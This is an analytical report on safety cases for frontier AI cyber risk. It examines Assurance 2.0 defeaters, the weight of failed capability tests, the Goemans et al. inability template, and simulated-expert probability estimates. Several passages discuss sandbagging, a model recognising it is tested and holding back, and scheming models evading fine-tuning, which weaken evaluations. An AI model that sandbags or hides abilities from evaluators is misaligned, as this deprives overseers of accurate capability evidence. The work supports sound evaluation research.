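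Exact defeaters are needed because, in an ordinary step, a false sub-claim or side-claim does not prove the parent claim false. Such a step has the form "if the sub-claims and side-claim are true, the parent is true". Concluding that the parent is false because one of them is false is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. For example, a street is wet if it has rained, but it can also be wet on a dry day because someone has washed it. Similarly, suppose a reviewer proves that M's test suite is nothing like real software, so that the side-claim is false. The parent claim that M cannot help attackers is then unsupported, but nobody has shown that it is false.

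### A cyber tree

An eliminative argument about hacking runs into the same fallacy. Take the claim, adapted from Goemans and colleagues, that model M cannot raise a novice to the level of an apprentice. The exact defeater is that it can, and the argument lists three ways in which M might do so:

```
CLAIM: M cannot raise a novice to apprentice level
|
+-- EXACT DEFEATER: M can raise a novice to apprentice level
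    |
    |  any one of these is enough
    |
    +-- F: M can do so by finding flaws in software
    +-- X: M can do so by exploiting flaws
    +-- N: M can do so by a new kind of attack
```

The defeater is true if any one route works, so this step joins its sub-claims with "or" rather than the "and" of an ordinary step. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a disjunctive decomposition.

Suppose novices who use M exploit flaws as well as apprentices do. Then X is true, so the defeater is true and the claim is false. The evaluators do not need to look at F or N.

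If the evaluators refute all three routes, the defeater should be false and the claim true, but the rules leave the defeater unsupported, and therefore the claim too. Under the rule that Bloomfield and colleagues give for an "or" step, the parent is true if any sub-claim and the side-claim are true, and is otherwise unsupported, so it can never be false. If the developer applies the rules as written, this tree can show that M is able to raise a novice but not that it is unable to.

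Bloomfield and colleagues' electrician example does not show this. They refute only one of its three routes, that the bulb will soon wear out, and do not develop the other two, about the switch and the wiring. The Clarissa software would not have exposed the problem either, because it did not yet support reasoning with refuted claims when they wrote the report.

The rule may look like an oversight, but it is logically correct. These two statements are easy to confuse:

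```
What the tree states:         if F or X or N, then M can raise a novice
What the developer needs:     if M can raise a novice, then F or X or N
```

The statement in the tree means only that each route would work. If F, X and N are all false, M might still be able to raise a novice in some other way, and to conclude that it cannot is to deny the antecedent. The statement the developer needs rules this out because it means that the list of routes is complete. In footnotes, Bloomfield and colleagues allow falsehood to pass upward when the sub-claims are equivalent to the parent, since the inference then holds in both directions. But their software does not interpret the wording of claims, so it cannot detect this equivalence. They advise the developer to rebuild the step with an exact defeater.

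In the cyber tree, the developer could replace the three routes with a second exact defeater, "M cannot raise a novice by any route". She would put three claims beneath it, joined by "and", each denying one of the routes, and a side-claim that there are no others. If all of these are true, the second defeater is true, the first is false, and the top claim is true. However, the second defeater only restates the top claim. The two negations cancel out, leaving an ordinary positive argument that depends on a complete list of routes. Looking for ways M could help a novice may turn up doubts that nobody would otherwise have raised, as it did for the engineers at BlackBerry QNX, but the developer must still show that the list is complete.

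The list in this tree is not complete. If M helps a novice to trick an employee into revealing a password, the novice has neither found nor exploited a flaw in software, and the method is old. The developer could add phishing, but then someone might think of another omission. She could also widen N to "any other kind of attack", which would make the list complete by definition. Goemans and colleagues do something similar when they divide all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. But evaluators cannot refute "any other kind of attack" by testing, since they would not know what to test. Widening N therefore moves the doubt from the side-claim to N, and the top claim is still unsupported. To close the case, the developer has to either assume that the remaining routes do not work or accept the doubt as a residual risk.

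### Weighing a failed test

Refuting even a single route takes evidence, and for hacking the evidence is usually a null result. Bloomfield and Rushby assess evidence with confirmation measures, formulas for how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. One of them comes from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War:

```
Good's measure  =  log [ P(E|C) / P(E|¬C) ]
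```

Here C is the claim that the model lacks some ability, ¬C is the claim that it has it, and E is its failure on the test. P(E|C) is the probability that a model without the ability would fail, and P(E|¬C) is the probability that a model with the ability would fail anyway, which can be called the test's miss rate. If failure is much more likely for an incapable model than for a capable one, the ratio is large and the failure is strong evidence. If both would probably fail, the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the failure is almost no evidence.

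The ratio also determines how far belief in C should move, because the odds on C after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Suppose the evaluators start with a belief of 0.7 that M lacks the ability, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that a model without the ability would always fail. If the miss rate is 0.05, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. The odds become 140 to 3, which is a belief of about 0.98. The table repeats the calculation for higher miss rates. All these numbers are illustrative.

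| Miss rate, P(E\|¬C) | Ratio | Good's measure (base 10) | Belief in C after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The bottom row shows why Bloomfield and Rushby do not judge evidence by the final belief alone. The final belief of 0.72 is fairly high, but it was almost as high before the evaluators ran the test. They might reasonably start much lower, for instance if the previous version of M had passed similar exercises. With a starting belief of 0.2, the same three miss rates would give final beliefs of about 0.83, 0.33 and 0.22.

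When a developer infers a useful claim, such as "M cannot exploit flaws", from a measured one, such as "M scored below the threshold", the useful claim counts as true if Good's measure is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero, and false if it is strongly negative. A miss rate of 0.9 would therefore leave the useful claim unsupported even though M failed every exercise.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for "strongly positive" and leave practitioners to propose their own. Each measure would also need its own threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a score of 0.26 as "rather lukewarm" on Keynes's measure, which is the logarithm of the ratio of belief after the evidence to belief before it. If belief starts at 0.7, the highest possible score is log(1/0.7), or about 0.15, so even a proof of inability would score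 below 0.26. On Good's measure, the test with a miss rate of 0.05 scores 1.30. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the various measures to agree when evidence is strong, but these two disagree in this case.

These probabilities are also personal judgements. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two of the reviewers used such probabilities to weigh the case's evidence. They found that the process made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors use the idea behind a measure without putting numbers on it.

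### What defeaters do to the miss rate

Undermining and undercutting defeaters of a null result are reasons to think that the miss rate is high. Suppose the evaluators put the miss rate at 0.05 and then learn of an undermining defeater, a 30% chance that the scoring script rejects every answer. A capable model could now fail because the script is broken or, if the script works, for the reasons already included in the 0.05. The miss rate becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.34, and the evaluators' confidence that the model lacks the capability falls from 0.98 to 0.87.

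Undercutting defeaters also raise the miss rate, the chance that a capable model would fail the test. If M had no debugger, too few attempts or poor prompts, a capable model might well have failed too. If M was sandbagging, its score did not depend on its ability. Removing one of these doubts lowers the miss rate again, a definite gain that a count of removed doubts does not show. A rebutting defeater, such as the use of M in an attack that requires the ability, leaves the miss rate unchanged and counts directly against C.

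Repeating the test adds less evidence than independent tests would, because every run shares any flaw in the set-up. Suppose there is an even chance that the set-up contains a flaw that would make any capable model fail every time. Without the flaw, a capable model would fail one run in ten. The miss rate for a single run is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and one failure raises belief in inability from 0.70 to 0.81. Ten failures raise it only to 0.82, because a flawed set-up would produce ten failures as surely as one, which keeps the miss rate for all ten runs together at about 0.5. Treating the runs as independent would mean raising 0.55 to the tenth power, which would wrongly put the belief above 0.99.

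Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general rule that explains this. After evidence E1, further evidence E2 multiplies belief in C by

```
P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)
```

so E2 is most valuable when it would be surprising given E1 alone, but expected if C is true as well. In the example, after one failure there is a 98% chance of another in the same set-up, whether or not M has the ability. A second failure therefore raises belief by less than 2%. But if another team builds its own set-up, with the same chance of a flaw but no flaws in common, one failure there would raise belief from 0.81 to 0.89. That is more than nine further runs in the original set-up could achieve.

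Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a similar restriction to human testers. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, they count as one trial. A second independent trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse this arithmetic in their own favour.

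Evaluators can estimate the miss rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. If the reference model fails one of twenty independent trials, the estimated miss rate is 0.05. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability, and without that figure nobody can judge how much evidence a null result provides.

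A control model has to resemble the model under test. A much stronger model might solve the exercises with poor prompts and no debugger, while a barely capable one would fail, so the control would make the miss rate look too low. Sandbagging causes a similar error. If M recognises that it is being tested and holds back, a control that does its best will pass exercises that M would deliberately fail. Kaur concludes that the null result is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

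## The 2024 template for a cyber inability argument

Evaluators can use a miss rate to judge how much weight to give one failed test. To justify releasing a model, a developer also needs an argument that connects such tests to the decision. Goemans and colleagues published a detailed template for such an argument about hacking in November 2024. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The model in the template is hypothetical and has no scores. A developer would supply its own tests, thresholds and results.

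### From the release decision to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not define "unacceptable". They assume that somebody else has already set the acceptable level of risk, taking the system's benefits into account, and they avoid numbers because numbers would suggest a rigour that the field does not have. They then break the claim down as follows (labels ending in "x" mark side-claims):

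```
C1.1  the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk
|
+-- C2.1  it gives no uplift in conventional attacks
|   |
|   +-- C3.1  it cannot raise a technical non-expert to
|   |   |     apprentice level against infrastructure
|   |   |
|   |   +-- C4.1  it stays below the threshold at finding flaws
|   |   |   |
|   |   |   +-- C6.1  it does so as an agent with human oversight
|   |   |   |   |
|   |   |   |   +-- C7.1  it scored no higher than an apprentice
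|   |   |   |   +-- C7.x  the evaluators drew out its ability
|   |   |   |       +-- C8.1  they tried hard enough
|   |   |   |       +-- C8.2  it was not sandbagging
|   |   |   |       +-- C8.x  nothing else hid its ability
|   |   |   |
|   |   |   +-- C6.x  the chosen ways of testing are sufficient
|   |   |
|   |   +-- C4.2  it stays below the threshold at exploiting flaws
|   |   |
|   |   +-- C4.x  the exercises and thresholds are adequate
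|   |       +-- C5.1  the exercises are adequate
|   |       +-- C5.2  the thresholds are adequate
|   |       +-- C5.x  nothing else about them matters
|   |
|   +-- C3.x  the developer chose the right scenarios
|
+-- C2.2  it poses no risk of novel attacks
+-- C2.x  every attack is either conventional or novel
```

Near the top, the template separates conventional attacks, which use techniques that people already observe and understand, from novel attacks, which would use currently unknown methods. It makes this split early because evaluators can test only for attacks they know about. The template therefore has no tests for novel attacks.

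For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues sort attackers into seven levels, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. Their worked example starts at the second level with the technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows little about security. The next level is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks for an attack, so they differ mainly in skill. Claim C3.1 is that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply.

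The template counts uplift only when a model raises attackers to a higher skill level, so it leaves out help that lets them launch more attacks at the same level. If a hundred apprentices each launch ten attacks a year and one attack in twenty succeeds, there are fifty successful attacks. A model that lets each apprentice launch a hundred attacks at the same success rate raises the total to five hundred without making anyone more skilled. Goemans and colleagues leave this problem to future research. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) accounts for it by estimating harm from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Across nine scenarios, no single factor consistently accounted for the harm that AI added. Most of these estimates came from a language model simulating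 security experts, and Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative.

To test C3.1, evaluators use two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The first suite ranges from locating a known flaw using a short description to discovering complex flaws that existing tools miss. In the worked example, the model attempts the exercises as an agent while a person watches and may give it hints or adjust its software. By varying the amount of help, the evaluators can find the least that the model needs to succeed. The branch ends with C7.1, the claim that the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline. The evidence for C7.1 is the test result and a second review to catch errors.

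C7.1 is easy to check, but it does not quite establish C3.1. A model that exactly matches the apprentice satisfies C7.1, although it has reached the level that C3.1 rules out. A larger problem is that C7.1 is about the model's score, while C3.1 is about a person using the model. Suppose apprentices solve ten of twenty exercises and the model solves eight. On three others, the model gets stuck on a mistake that any data analyst would notice. An analyst working with the model would then solve eleven, more than the apprentice. The overseer's hints would reveal some of these cases if the evaluators counted a success with hints as a success. A trial in which non-experts use the model would measure the combination directly, but Goemans and colleagues work through only the automated test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a related error in its checklist of defeaters, in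 which "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the claims below.

C7.x requires the evaluators to have drawn out as much of the AI model's ability as the risk model calls for. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort when the attacker is unsophisticated. For the most capable attackers, they expect evaluators to keep improving the prompts, agent software and fine-tuning until the AI model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work improves its performance little. Independent reviewers should then see a report and the transcripts. The lower standard for amateurs seems risky, because an amateur can download agent software that an expert wrote.

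### Does failing the easiest scenario rule out the harder ones?

Nobody can test every combination of attacker, method and target, so Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that involve the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI model cannot help with these, they consider it unlikely that another area would be of high concern. The AI Security Institute similarly reasons that a model incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely to be incapable of more difficult ones.

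This reasoning works only if any model that could help in a harder scenario could also help in the easiest one. That is true when the harder scenario requires the same skills and some more, but it can be false when the two scenarios require different skills. For example, an amateur needs help with every stage of an attack, while a state's hacking team may need help with only one, such as searching a million lines of code for a rare type of flaw. A model that could do only this could be very useful to the team but would be nearly useless to the amateur, who would not know what to do with the flaw.

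Test results support the ordering on average. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), the lower-ranked models, such as DeepSeek V3, solved only the very easy exercises and some of the easy ones. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved all the very easy exercises and over 40% and 25% of the difficult ones, respectively. But a model's skills can be uneven. On the same benchmark, Qwen 3 solved fewer than half of the medium exercises but, like Claude 4 Sonnet, solved every exercise on attacking websites.

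Training data is one cause of this unevenness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), large datasets have made AI systems particularly good at certain tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities in public code. How difficult a task is for a model therefore depends partly on its training data, and may differ from how difficult the task is for people.

Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse. That result casts some doubt on the idea that scenarios can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, but it does not directly test the "easiest" reasoning. They found no model that failed in the easy scenarios and helped in the hard ones, but they could hardly have found one with this method, because they told the simulated experts to assume that a model able to solve a given exercise could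 also solve all the easier ones.

The template's worked example is not the easiest scenario by its own standards. A novice with no technical skills is one skill level below the data analyst, and critical infrastructure is harder to attack than what Goemans and colleagues call a soft target. Murray and colleagues estimate that the AI systems of late 2025 increased harm most, relative to the level without AI, in a scenario where amateurs send phishing messages. A developer that filled in only the worked branch would not test for that scenario.

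The reasoning is more convincing when a model fails the easiest exercises in every skill an attacker might need, so a developer could look for the easiest scenario for each skill instead of one easiest scenario overall. This would take more tests, but far fewer than testing every combination.

### The eight defeaters

Goemans and colleagues attach eight defeaters to the template without sorting them by type. All eight are best read as undercutting defeaters, because in each case the evidence could be accurate and still fail to support the claim.

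| Defeater | Claim in doubt | Evidence that could still be accurate | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2.1: a novel attack may cause harm before anyone can respond | C2.2 | the developer monitors for new attacks | none |
| D2.2: developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model | C2.2 | the developer has an emergency protocol | none |
| D3.1: some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security | C3.x | experts approved the list of scenarios | work with national cybersecurity authorities |
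| D5.1: evaluators may choose exercises that the model does badly on | C5.1 | the scores are correct | outside review of the exercises, or a shared standard |
| D5.2: a combined score may not show the full breadth of the model's ability | C5.2 | the scores are correct | the same |
| D8.1: some people hide the improvements they make to models | C8.1 | the evaluators follow public leaderboards | conservative thresholds |
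| D8.2: a state may have better private data for fine-tuning | C8.1 | the model failed after the evaluators' fine-tuning | conservative thresholds |
| D8.3: a model that schemes may hold back despite fine-tuning | C8.2 | the model failed after the evaluators' fine-tuning | check that ability grows smoothly from one model to the next |

The eight defeaters do not include a rebutting defeater that someone has used the model in a real attack, or an undermining defeater that the scores are wrong. The second review of the results should catch wrong scores. A defeater's type depends partly on which claim a critic has in mind. D8.3, for example, undercuts the inference from a low score to inability, but it also rebuts C8.2, since a model that holds back is sandbagging.

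Goemans and colleagues do not answer D2.1 or D2.2, but say that a comprehensive safety case would need to. They also use the label D8.2 twice, so there are nine doubts in all. The other D8.2, which concerns C8.2, is that fine-tuning might fail to bring out a hidden ability, either because the worked examples do not suit the model or because the training does not carry over to new exercises. They do not answer this doubt either. Even for D8.3, they offer the trend across models only as some evidence against a sudden jump in ability, and leave the full answer to a later case.

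The answers the template does give vary in strength. One is to set a conservative threshold, well below the dangerous level, so that a model stays harmless even if somebody improves it after release. To choose that threshold, the developer has to estimate how large those improvements could be. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% on one set of exercises, so the margin might have to be very large. The worked example has no margin, because its threshold is the apprentice's own score.

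Outside review is a good answer to D5.1, since an independent reviewer does not share the developer's interest in a release. It is less useful against D5.2. Suppose the threshold is half the exercises, and a model solves only the website exercises, which make up 30% of the suite, but solves all of them. The model stays below the threshold even though it could give somebody attacking a website all the help they needed. A reviewer could approve every exercise and still miss this problem. To catch it, evaluators would have to report scores for each type of exercise and also test complete attacks, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most evaluations test isolated skills.

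Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for three side-claims, which they leave as assumptions. C2.x is safe to assume, since a novel attack is by definition one that is not conventional. C5.x is the assumption that only the content and thresholds of the exercises matter. C8.x is the assumption that a capable model would score badly only if it sandbagged or the evaluators put in too little effort.

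C8.x is doubtful because Goemans and colleagues define insufficient effort as evaluators doing less than the attacker could foreseeably do. A technique invented after release may not be foreseeable, so it may count as neither insufficient effort nor sandbagging. Under Assurance 2.0, an assumption counts as true only if the developer justifies it, so C5.x and C8.x would leave the top claim unsupported until somebody argued for them.

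Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, describing uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for such safety cases. They also ask for a way to tell which defeaters matter most. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* later tried to provide one, partly by assigning each defeater a probability.

### Attacks that nobody has seen before

C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, rests on three pieces of evidence about the developer's practices rather than the model's capabilities. The developer watches for new kinds of attack after release, has a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears, and has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

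This branch is therefore no longer an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues define inability as a lack of capability "even absent any safeguards", and a safeguard as any technical or social mechanism for preventing, mitigating or managing risk. Monitoring and withdrawal are both safeguards by this definition. Here the developer argues that it would limit the harm in time, which is closer to a control argument.

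This evidence also cannot show that there is "no risk", because monitoring detects an attack only after it has begun. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates how a fuller argument might look, using invented figures. In the example, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It also claims that no novel attack in the past caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection, and infers that an attack using AI would not do so either. At best, this argument puts an upper limit on the damage. It also assumes that attacks using AI will spread no faster than earlier ones, which is one of the points a worried reader would want evidence for.

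The emergency protocol is useless if the developer has published the model's weights, because other people can keep running their copies. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling. But they define a novel attack as one that nobody can foresee in enough detail to test for. This also makes any remaining doubt about monitoring hard to assess, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests arguing instead that society is resilient enough to withstand such an attack.

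In 2024, Goemans and colleagues noted that no earlier language model had led to novel attacks and called the prospect speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI systems have since been improving, though unevenly, at all tasks relevant to cyberattacks. A list of plausible attacks that experts draw up before a release could therefore soon be out of date.

### Criticism from safety engineers

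Feakins and colleagues use C2.2 as an example of how AI researchers misuse the notation of safety engineering, because it rests on evidence with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. The criticism of C2.2 is fair, although Claims Arguments Evidence allows evidence to support a claim directly at the bottom of a diagram. This works for C7.1, where the reported score clearly makes the claim true. But C2.2 is a sweeping claim about unknown attacks, and its evidence is mostly a set of procedures. The missing steps matter because they can hide assumptions, such as the one about how fast attacks spread that the seven-day argument exposes.

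Feakins and colleagues' broader objection, that AI developers rely on finding no problems at release, applies to the conventional branch. They list the template among the safety cases that cover only deployment or have little about development. They would like such cases to include steps such as changing the training to limit what a model learns about chemical and biological weapons.

For hacking, a developer might similarly remove working exploits from the training data. This would strengthen an inability case, because evaluators would have a reason to expect the model to fail before they ran any tests, and the earlier calculations would start from a higher probability that it lacks the ability. But this may be harder for hacking than for weapons, since a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

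Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept, meant to show that such a safety case could be viable in principle, and they warn that some of its claims could turn out to be false. The AI Security Institute adds that a full safety case would also cover topics such as the developer's safety culture and staff training.

This is a reasonable reply to the criticism of C2.2, because a later version could supply the missing argument. It is a weaker reply to the objection about testing at release, because an inability argument of this kind consists mainly of tests on a finished model, and filling in more of the template would not change that. The AI Security Institute also said it would like organisations to start applying such templates to real systems, so the gaps matter in practice.

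### Keeping the case up to date

Even a good inability case can become outdated, because new agent software may let a model succeed at tasks it used to fail. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published a month before the template, left open when and how developers should update a case after deployment. Goemans and colleagues propose a written procedure for revising the case when circumstances change, but do not develop it further.

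Engineers in other fields had already worked on this problem. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with coining the term "dynamic safety cases" for the idea of assuring a system's safety throughout its life. Safety performance indicators are measurements that engineers use to detect when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires them.

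Cârlan and colleagues applied both ideas to advanced AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the result as a system for revising safety cases semi-automatically, with claims linked to live measurements and arguments in a "checkable" form. They say Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a "cyber-related template" but do not name it. It was probably the template by Goemans and colleagues, the only cyber template that Lee, Zhu and colleagues include in their comparison of approaches.

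In the worked branch, an indicator for C8.1 might be the model's highest published score on a public hacking benchmark. If new agent software pushed that score past a preset limit, the developer would have to review C8.1 and every claim above it. This would catch public improvements that make the original elicitation look inadequate, but not improvements that attackers keep secret. The developer also cannot choose an indicator for a kind of attack that it has not imagined.

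## An attempt to put numbers on the template's doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025) assigned probabilities to the template's defeaters. Steve Barrett and five colleagues wrote it for the AI Governance Taskforce, an Arcadia Impact research programme. They also used Assurance 2.0 to calculate how much confidence a developer could have in one part of the argument.

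### A panel of simulated experts

Some of the probabilities in a safety case are forecasts, such as the probability that executives would switch off a profitable model. Forecasters often estimate such probabilities with the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had neither the time nor the access to recruit human experts, so they simulated a panel with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

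They ran fifty copies of the model and gave each copy one of forty roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, high enough to produce a range of views. If the standard deviation of the fifty estimates was below ten percentage points, the exercise stopped. Otherwise each copy received a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average giving more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds. This weighting is questionable, because a copy that repeats a wrong answer five times counts for more than one that corrects itself.

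Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Metaculus had posted all of them after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the answers could not have been in the data. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for instance, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The panel was better calibrated than the website's users, even though the users' forecasts could draw on news from more than six months after the model's data ended.

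However, good calibration does not require much insight. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help predict which events would happen. Barrett and colleagues attribute the panel's better calibration to its less extreme probabilities, so it may have benefited in this way.

### The estimates

The panel then estimated the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters holds. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times, and the last column gives the standard deviation across those runs.

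| Defeater | Probability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| D8.2: attackers have better private data | 73% | 4 |
| D2.1: harm comes before anyone can respond | 71% | 6 |
| D3.1: some methods of attack are secret | 69% | 5 |
| D5.2: a combined score hides some abilities | 68% | 5 |
| D2.2: developers have reasons not to withdraw a model | 67% | 6 |
| D5.1: evaluators choose unsuitable exercises | 66% | 4 |
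| D8.1: people hide their improvements to models | 62% | 7 |
| D8.3: a scheming model evades fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Under Assurance 2.0, one true defeater is enough to leave the top claim unsupported, and these figures, taken at face value, make at least one likely. D8.2 alone has a probability of 73%, so the chance that none of the eight doubts holds is at most 27%, or about 1 in 3,700 if they are independent. The argument is unfinished, however, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts. The figures also leave out the template's ninth doubt, the second of two labelled D8.2.

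Barrett and colleagues count the small spread between runs as a strength. It shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that its estimates are accurate, since a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is also repeatable. Fifty copies of one model share the same training data and gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people with different experience.

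The Metaculus test is also weak evidence about these particular estimates. Every Metaculus question had a definite answer by a certain date, whereas D2.1 in the paper's table reads "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" and specifies no developer, period or amount of harm. No event could show whether its estimate of 71% was right. Seven quite different doubts all received between 62% and 73%, roughly what one would expect from a panel that found each statement plausible and knew little else about it.

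Part of the gap between the 19% for D8.3 and the other figures may come from the wording. D8.3 requires both that the model schemes and that fine-tuning fails to expose it, while most of the others describe a single broad tendency. The figure is also old. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended more than three years ago, before developers had built any of today's leading models, and whether a model can hide an ability from its evaluators surely depends on the model. It is also odd to ask a language model how likely language models are to deceive people. Barrett and colleagues published their script, so anyone could repeat the exercise with a current model, but the question would still need improving.

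### Seven numbers for one claim

For the confidence calculation, Barrett and colleagues used their claim that a developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it, and each has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. They chose all the probabilities for illustration:

| Sub-claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the side-claim | Product |
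|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A further side-claim, with a probability of 0.8, is that the three activities follow one another without delay.

Assurance 2.0 had two ways to combine such numbers. The product method assumes that the parts are independent and multiplies them:

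```
0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8  =  0.17
```

The paper rounds this to 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a part is 1 minus its probability:

```
0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2  =  1.5
1 − 1.5  =  −0.5, which counts as 0
```

The result is a lower bound, so the 0 means only that these numbers guarantee no confidence at all.

Barrett and colleagues then ask how high the seven probabilities would have to be for 95% confidence in the claim, if all seven were equal. With the sum of doubts, the total may be at most 0.05, so each doubt may be at most 0.05/7, or about 0.0071, and each probability must be at least 0.9929. With the product method, the seventh power of the probability must be at least 0.95, so each probability must be at least 0.9927. The two answers are close because (1 − d)⁷ nearly equals 1 − 7d when a doubt d is small. Either way, each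 part needs a probability of about 99.3%, and they doubt that anyone could justify such a figure for a forecast about how a company will behave.

In their derivation, they wrongly state that if the doubts are independent, the probability that at least one is true equals the sum of the doubts. They also list independence among the assumptions of the sum-of-doubts method. Two independent doubts of 10% each are both true 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one is true is 19%. That chance reaches 20% only if the two can never be true together, and it falls to 10% if they are always true together. The sum is therefore never too low, whatever the relationship between the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accordingly list the method as making no assumptions about dependence.

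The correction leaves the 0 and the 99.3% unchanged but changes how to read them. If we assume nothing about how the seven parts depend on each other, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the probability of the weakest part. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier expected reasonable estimates to lie between the sum of doubts and the product, but the true figure can exceed the product if the parts tend to succeed or fail together. That is plausible here because the same team and budget might support all three activities.

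The seven-day claim can also be true when one of its sub-claims is false. If detection takes two days, revision two and withdrawal one, the total is five days, even though monitoring missed its one-day target. The product method gives the chance that every sub-claim is true, and the chance of meeting the deadline is at least that high.

By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either method for general use, because both give very low results and largely ignore the structure of the argument. They reworked this fragment as an example and still multiplied the probabilities. A developer can revise the safety case only after detecting the attack, and can withdraw the model under this procedure only after the revision. The probabilities therefore assume that the previous stage succeeded, so multiplying them is correct even though the stages are not independent. Bloomfield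 and Rushby get about 0.22, before counting the side-claim about delays, and in this case the low result comes from the inputs.

### The same arithmetic for failed hacking tests

The fragment concerns detection and withdrawal, so its results do not bear on whether a model's failure on proxy tasks shows that it cannot hack. Barrett and colleagues did not do the calculation for the capability branch, where that inference belongs.

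Barrett and colleagues note that one part of that branch, the claim about the model's score (C7.1), can have a probability of 1. The claim of no uplift in conventional attacks also rests on nine other parts, counting the whole branch on exploiting flaws as one. They include the adequacy of the exercises, the effort put into elicitation and the absence of sandbagging. If the doubts are added up, the nine would need an average probability of about 99.4% to give 95% confidence in the claim.

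That calculation may be too pessimistic, because some doubts have a common cause. Suppose the only doubt is a 10% chance that the evaluators' agent software was too weak, which would spoil the tests of both finding and exploiting flaws. The developer should then be 90% confident in the two results together. Subtracting 10% for each test counts the same weakness twice and gives 80%, while multiplying the two 90% confidences gives 81%.

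Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method also allows confidence to rise when separate evidence supports the same claim. Suppose two teams build their own tests and each result justifies 90% confidence that the model cannot exploit flaws. If the teams' doubts are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, so confidence rises to 99%. If both teams would miss the same technique, confidence may stay at 90%. A developer would have to argue that the doubts are independent, which is difficult when evaluators read the same papers and use similar agents.

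The newer method also allows weighted averaging, which would be misleading here. When an argument divides into separate hazards or operating conditions, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each part, weighted by its share of the risk. This makes sense for an aircraft that meets rain on some flights and sun on others. But suppose a developer is 95% confident that a model cannot help with phishing, 95% confident that it cannot help find software flaws, and 50% confident that it cannot help exploit them. The equally weighted average is 80%, but the chance that the model cannot help with any of the three tasks is at most 50%. The developer also cannot fix the weights in advance, because an attacker can choose the task where the model helps most.

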